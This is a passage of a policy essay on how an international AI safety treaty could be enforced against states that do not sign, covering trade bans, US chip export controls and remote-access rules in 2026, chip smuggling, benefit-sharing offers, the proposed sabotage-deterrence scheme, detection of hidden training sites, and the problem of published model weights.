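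The ban is much harder to apply to goods than to AI services. A regulator can usually identify a company that sells access to a chatbot and order it to stop. It is harder to tell whether a car breaks the ban, because a supplier may have used an uncertified model to write some of its software, and only the supplier's records would show it. If an engineer used the same model to improve the shape of a bolt, nothing in the bolt would reveal it. The ozone treaty's members gave up their planned ban on goods made with CFCs for this reason, even though they had a chemical to test for.

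Software can detect the statistical marks that some developers hide in their models' output. But a developer who refuses the rules has no reason to add such marks, and rewriting a text can remove them.

Customs officers also could not tell from a product's country of origin whether uncertified AI helped make it, because a factory in a certified country can rent an uncertified model over the internet, or download one and run it on its own machines. They could instead refuse every product of a certain type from uncertified countries, whether or not AI was used to make it. That would be easy to enforce, but it would punish firms that had used no AI and be expensive for members. The ozone ban covered a few chemicals and six groups of goods, while AI is spreading into most industries. If China were uncertified, a ban like this could affect a large part of world trade, and few exporters would believe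 that members would carry it out.

A ban limited to AI products is more realistic, and the European Union already has one. Scholefield and colleagues compare the certification scheme to the AI Act, which keeps AI systems that break its rules out of the European market. They think a similar agreement that included the United States and China could give other states a powerful incentive to sign. Such an agreement would put the most pressure on countries whose developers depend on exports, and hardly any on a government building a model for its own army. Trager's proposal covers only civilian AI.

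### Who controls the chips

Withholding supplies looks more promising, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, according to Scher and colleagues. Three firms, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all the fast memory used alongside the processor. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

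The nuclear suppliers agreed on their rules by consensus. The United States has relied more on its own law, which it applies to goods made abroad. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, American export rules can cover an item made in a foreign factory with American technology, software or equipment, even if it never passes through the United States. In December 2024 the government extended these rules to many foreign chip-making machines if they contain even one American-designed chip, and told exporters to presume that they do. It also restricted sales of fast memory to China.

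This method is quick because Washington does not need every supplier's consent, though allies must still tolerate it. The 2024 rules exempted exports of machines from Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted their own controls. Senators have since proposed bills to make both countries match American restrictions, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).

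### American rules towards China in late 2026

| How a Chinese company might get computing power | American rule in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips | Barred |
| Buy Nvidia's older H200 chips | Licensed sales to selected customers, with a 25 per cent duty |
| Rent chips in another country | The data centre's supplier needs a licence above a set amount of computing power |
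| Get chips through Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Shipments to these countries need a licence, with an exception for American companies |

Allowing the H200 sales reversed an earlier ban. American officials seem to have concluded that selling China a slightly older chip would slow its efforts to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026), citing Nvidia's accounts, puts the sales at less than 1 per cent of the company's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. Chinese policy may partly explain the low sales, since officials in Beijing had considered limiting imports to companies that also bought Chinese chips.

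Renting chips abroad was a larger gap, because the old rules covered the shipment of chips, and a Chinese company could legally use chips in Malaysia that it could not import. Under a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China or other restricted countries more than a set amount of computing power. If a data centre's operator will not say who its customers are, the supplier must assume that it needs a licence (The Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026). Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get one.

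The rule also reaches chips that left the United States years ago. A foreign data centre needs permission to start renting them to Chinese companies above the limit, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. That would add a trade ban to the supply control.

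The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common model from 2022. On Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumptions about efficiency, that many chips could perform 10^24 operations, the level at which their draft treaty would ban training altogether, in about 16 days. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 would take about five months, and 10^26 more than four years. The limit could therefore keep a Chinese company from matching the American leaders, but would not stop the company from training a model that safety campaigners consider too dangerous.

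The United States designed its chip controls to preserve a lead over China. A Chinese developer that accepted every safety audit would still be unable to buy a Blackwell chip. The nuclear suppliers would sell a reactor to a country that opened all its nuclear material to inspectors, so a buyer gained something by accepting the rules. To draw China into an agreement, the chip controls would need to allow sales on a similar condition.

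### Smuggled chips, rented chips and Chinese chips

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for a large training cluster if one buyer had collected them all.

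The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms, shows how slowly a government may act on a suspicion. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. By November 2026 the department had still not added the company to its trade blacklist, and the treasury secretary publicly complained about the delay. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed to avoid upsetting relations with China, according to ETV Bharat. Huang's resignation followed scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed.

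Legal renting may matter more than smuggling. The Institute for Progress, another Washington research group, estimated that rented foreign chips could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Rimjhim Singh reports these figures in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, along with a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers built their latest models with Blackwell chips. If he is right, the developers may have acted legally, because they could have rented the chips abroad before the new rule.

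Chinese chips are improving but cannot yet fully replace Nvidia's. Huawei's Ascend 910C can train and run models, though Tom's Hardware places it behind Nvidia's chips in performance. Chinese companies still work hard to rent and smuggle Nvidia's chips, which is good evidence that they prefer them or cannot get enough Chinese ones. But the controls also give China a reason to spend heavily on catching up, as American limits on enriched uranium did for Argentina. If China succeeds, it can also supply other countries that refuse an agreement, and the United States will lose its main means of pressure on all of them.

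### Offers to share the benefits

A government might join an agreement to get access to AI that it could not build itself. Scholefield and colleagues describe two ways to provide that access. Members could run an international laboratory together, or the leading countries could share chips, models and services with the rest. They also cite an argument that sharing would benefit the leading countries, because their companies would gain customers.

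Such offers would probably work best with countries that have no leading developer. Malaysia, for example, could stop its data centres from serving an outlaw developer if it received enough computing power for its own hospitals and universities. This would make it harder for the developer to move its work abroad, at a modest price. Buying out a leading developer would cost much more, because a single large AI data centre can cost several times what governments have pledged to the ozone treaty's fund since 1991, and the owners would also want compensation for the profits they would lose.

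For many uses, dangerous AI has a harmless substitute, as CFCs did. A hospital can use a model that reads scans and has no dangerous abilities, but that model would not help an army that wants to outthink its enemies.

The leaders can share AI more safely by giving access over the internet than by handing over chips or model files, because the provider can watch for misuse and cut off access. A government could misuse chips or files it holds, as India misused its Canadian research reactor. But the recipient may object to the provider's control, since a hospital system that a foreign government can switch off gives it little reason to give up a national programme.

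### Threats of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that threats could restrain the largest powers without a treaty. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

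They argue that a state with far better AI than anyone else could dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Before either could happen, rivals would spy on the project and then sabotage it, first through covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and later perhaps by attacking power supplies or bombing data centres. Data centres are large and fragile, so the sabotage would probably succeed. A government that expects this has little reason to start such a project. The authors think the great powers are already in roughly this position, and suggest making it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities.

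Unlike a treaty, the scheme doesn't need the refusing state's consent. Its main weakness is that nobody has agreed what would trigger an attack. Instruments can detect a nuclear test, but AI abilities grow gradually, and a rival may learn too late that a project has reached the threshold. It may also mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid for dominance. Developers can copy a trained model to another site in hours, so bombing the original site may achieve nothing.

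Iraq continued its nuclear programme in secret after Israel bombed its reactor, and a state that expected sabotage might similarly move its chips underground or spread them over many sites. The attacks on Iraq and Iran also struck countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a nuclear war. That makes the threat of bombing hard to believe. Covert sabotage is less risky and so a more credible threat.

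### What outsiders can see of a secret training run

The sabotage scheme and the draft treaties both depend on finding the project first. A large data centre is easy to find because it takes up a lot of land, draws as much power as a town and gives off heat that satellites can measure. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

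Their assumptions about chip speed allow a rough estimate of what a hidden site could do.

| H100 chips | Could spies find the site? | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100 | Perhaps not | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
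| 16 | Very hard | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |

Real training often runs at less than half this speed, and very large clusters lose time to faults and communication, so training would probably take longer than these times. Still, a site with 1,000 chips might escape notice and could reach the European threshold within a year.

The table will also go out of date as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, in about two years 10^24 operations would achieve what 10^25 achieve today, and a site with 100 chips could do what one with nearly 1,000 does now. Their draft therefore also bans some AI research. They estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so inspectors could interview many of the critical ones. But they concede that a small group working on a new approach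 with ordinary computers could go unnoticed.

From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one answering customers' questions, so with today's chips, inspectors would need regular physical access to tell them apart. Secure monitoring devices inside the chips could eventually do some of the inspectors' work, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take two to five years to develop. Both methods require the host government's cooperation, so other states would have to rely on spies and informants in a country that has refused the treaty. The draft offers informants and their families asylum, which might have helped someone like Chang Hsien-yi, who reported on Taiwan's nuclear programme to the CIA.

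### How draft treaties treat states that do not sign

Proposals for an AI treaty differ in how hard they would press the states outside it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, borrowed from the NPT and the CWC to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder treaty that would let developers train models above a computing threshold if auditors approved the model, its security and the company's management. A network of national AI safety institutes could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would be effective only if the United States and China joined. They would encourage other states to join mainly by offering joint research, shared benefits and access to members' markets.

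The conditional treaty would let developers keep working, so governments would give up less by joining, and fewer would probably want to refuse. A state that wanted no foreign auditors would still be hard to bring in.

The MIRI draft would be far stricter, banning training above 10^24 operations and monitoring training above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps two years before someone elsewhere caught up. They therefore think outsiders must stop too, whether or not those outsiders agree.

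| | Member | Member that is leaving | Non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | May buy them; inspectors monitor clusters above 16 H100s | Must hand over or disable its clusters | Members normally refuse to sell |
| Chip-making machines | The United States and China must both approve each transfer | Must hand over or disable them | Members normally refuse to sell |
| Checks | Declarations, monitoring and up to 20 challenge inspections a year | Must help prove that it cannot build dangerous systems | Surveillance by members' intelligence services |
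| Sabotage or military strikes | Allowed as a last resort | Allowed as a last resort | Allowed as a last resort |

Members would normally try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. An attacker would have to publicly state its targets and when it would stop, and could not seize territory or change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. These rules are clearer than the sabotage scheme proposed by Hendrycks and his co-authors because they define in advance what is forbidden.

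Their legal basis is weak against non-members. Under the general law of treaties, an agreement cannot impose duties on a state that has not accepted it. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but that right applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would not count a training run as one. A non-member has also made no promise not to retaliate.

The MIRI draft's withdrawal clause improves on the NPT's, which North Korea used to leave overnight. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the state must give up its chips. A government determined to leave could ignore these requirements, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties on North Korea did not stop it. But refusing to comply would at least be an early and obvious warning.

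Under the draft treaty, China and the United States would at first be the only members of its governing council. Either could veto the council's decisions, and together they could amend the treaty without anyone else's vote. India has objected to the NPT's two classes of member for more than fifty years, and it would have a stronger complaint about this treaty, because either China or the United States could also stop it from buying machines to build its own chip industry. A seat on the council might answer that objection, but the draft allows for one without promising it.

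The same structure weakens inspections of the two most important members. The MIRI draft requires both the United States and China to consent to a challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. No single member can do this under the CWC. Each country could still use its own intelligence service to watch the other, and refusing an inspection would arouse suspicion.

### After a developer publishes the weights

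Almost all of these methods become less effective once a developer publishes a dangerous model's trained parameters, or weights. People in any country can download the weights within hours and make more copies. A regulator can fine the developer and order websites to remove the file, but it cannot recall the copies, and a trade ban or raid would also come too late to stop them from spreading.

Limits on large training clusters do little to restrict people who only want to run an existing model. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, and these have 1,280 gigabytes of combined memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each. The same chips could also retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, which often takes little computing. The draft bans retraining an existing model with more than 10^23 operations, but under the draft's assumptions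 16 chips could reach that limit in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues recognise that controls on running models would have to be more invasive than controls on training them, and they want a halt before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

The United States has instead loosened its export law. The November rule cancelled a Biden-era control on exports of some model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The government had never enforced that control, which did not cover published weights. Rimjhim Singh reports that American policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. A ban could keep law-abiding American companies from using these models, but criminals could still download them.

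Companies that rent out chips could still help by refusing customers who run a banned model on a large scale, which would matter for harms that need thousands of copies working at once. Software firms could fix the flaws that the model is good at finding, and laboratories that make DNA to order could screen requests more strictly. These defences work better with warning, so a rule requiring developers to test a model and share the results some months before publishing it would help more than any penalty afterwards. The EU's AI Act already applies its testing duties to open-weight models above the systemic-risk threshold, but only if the developer offers them in Europe.
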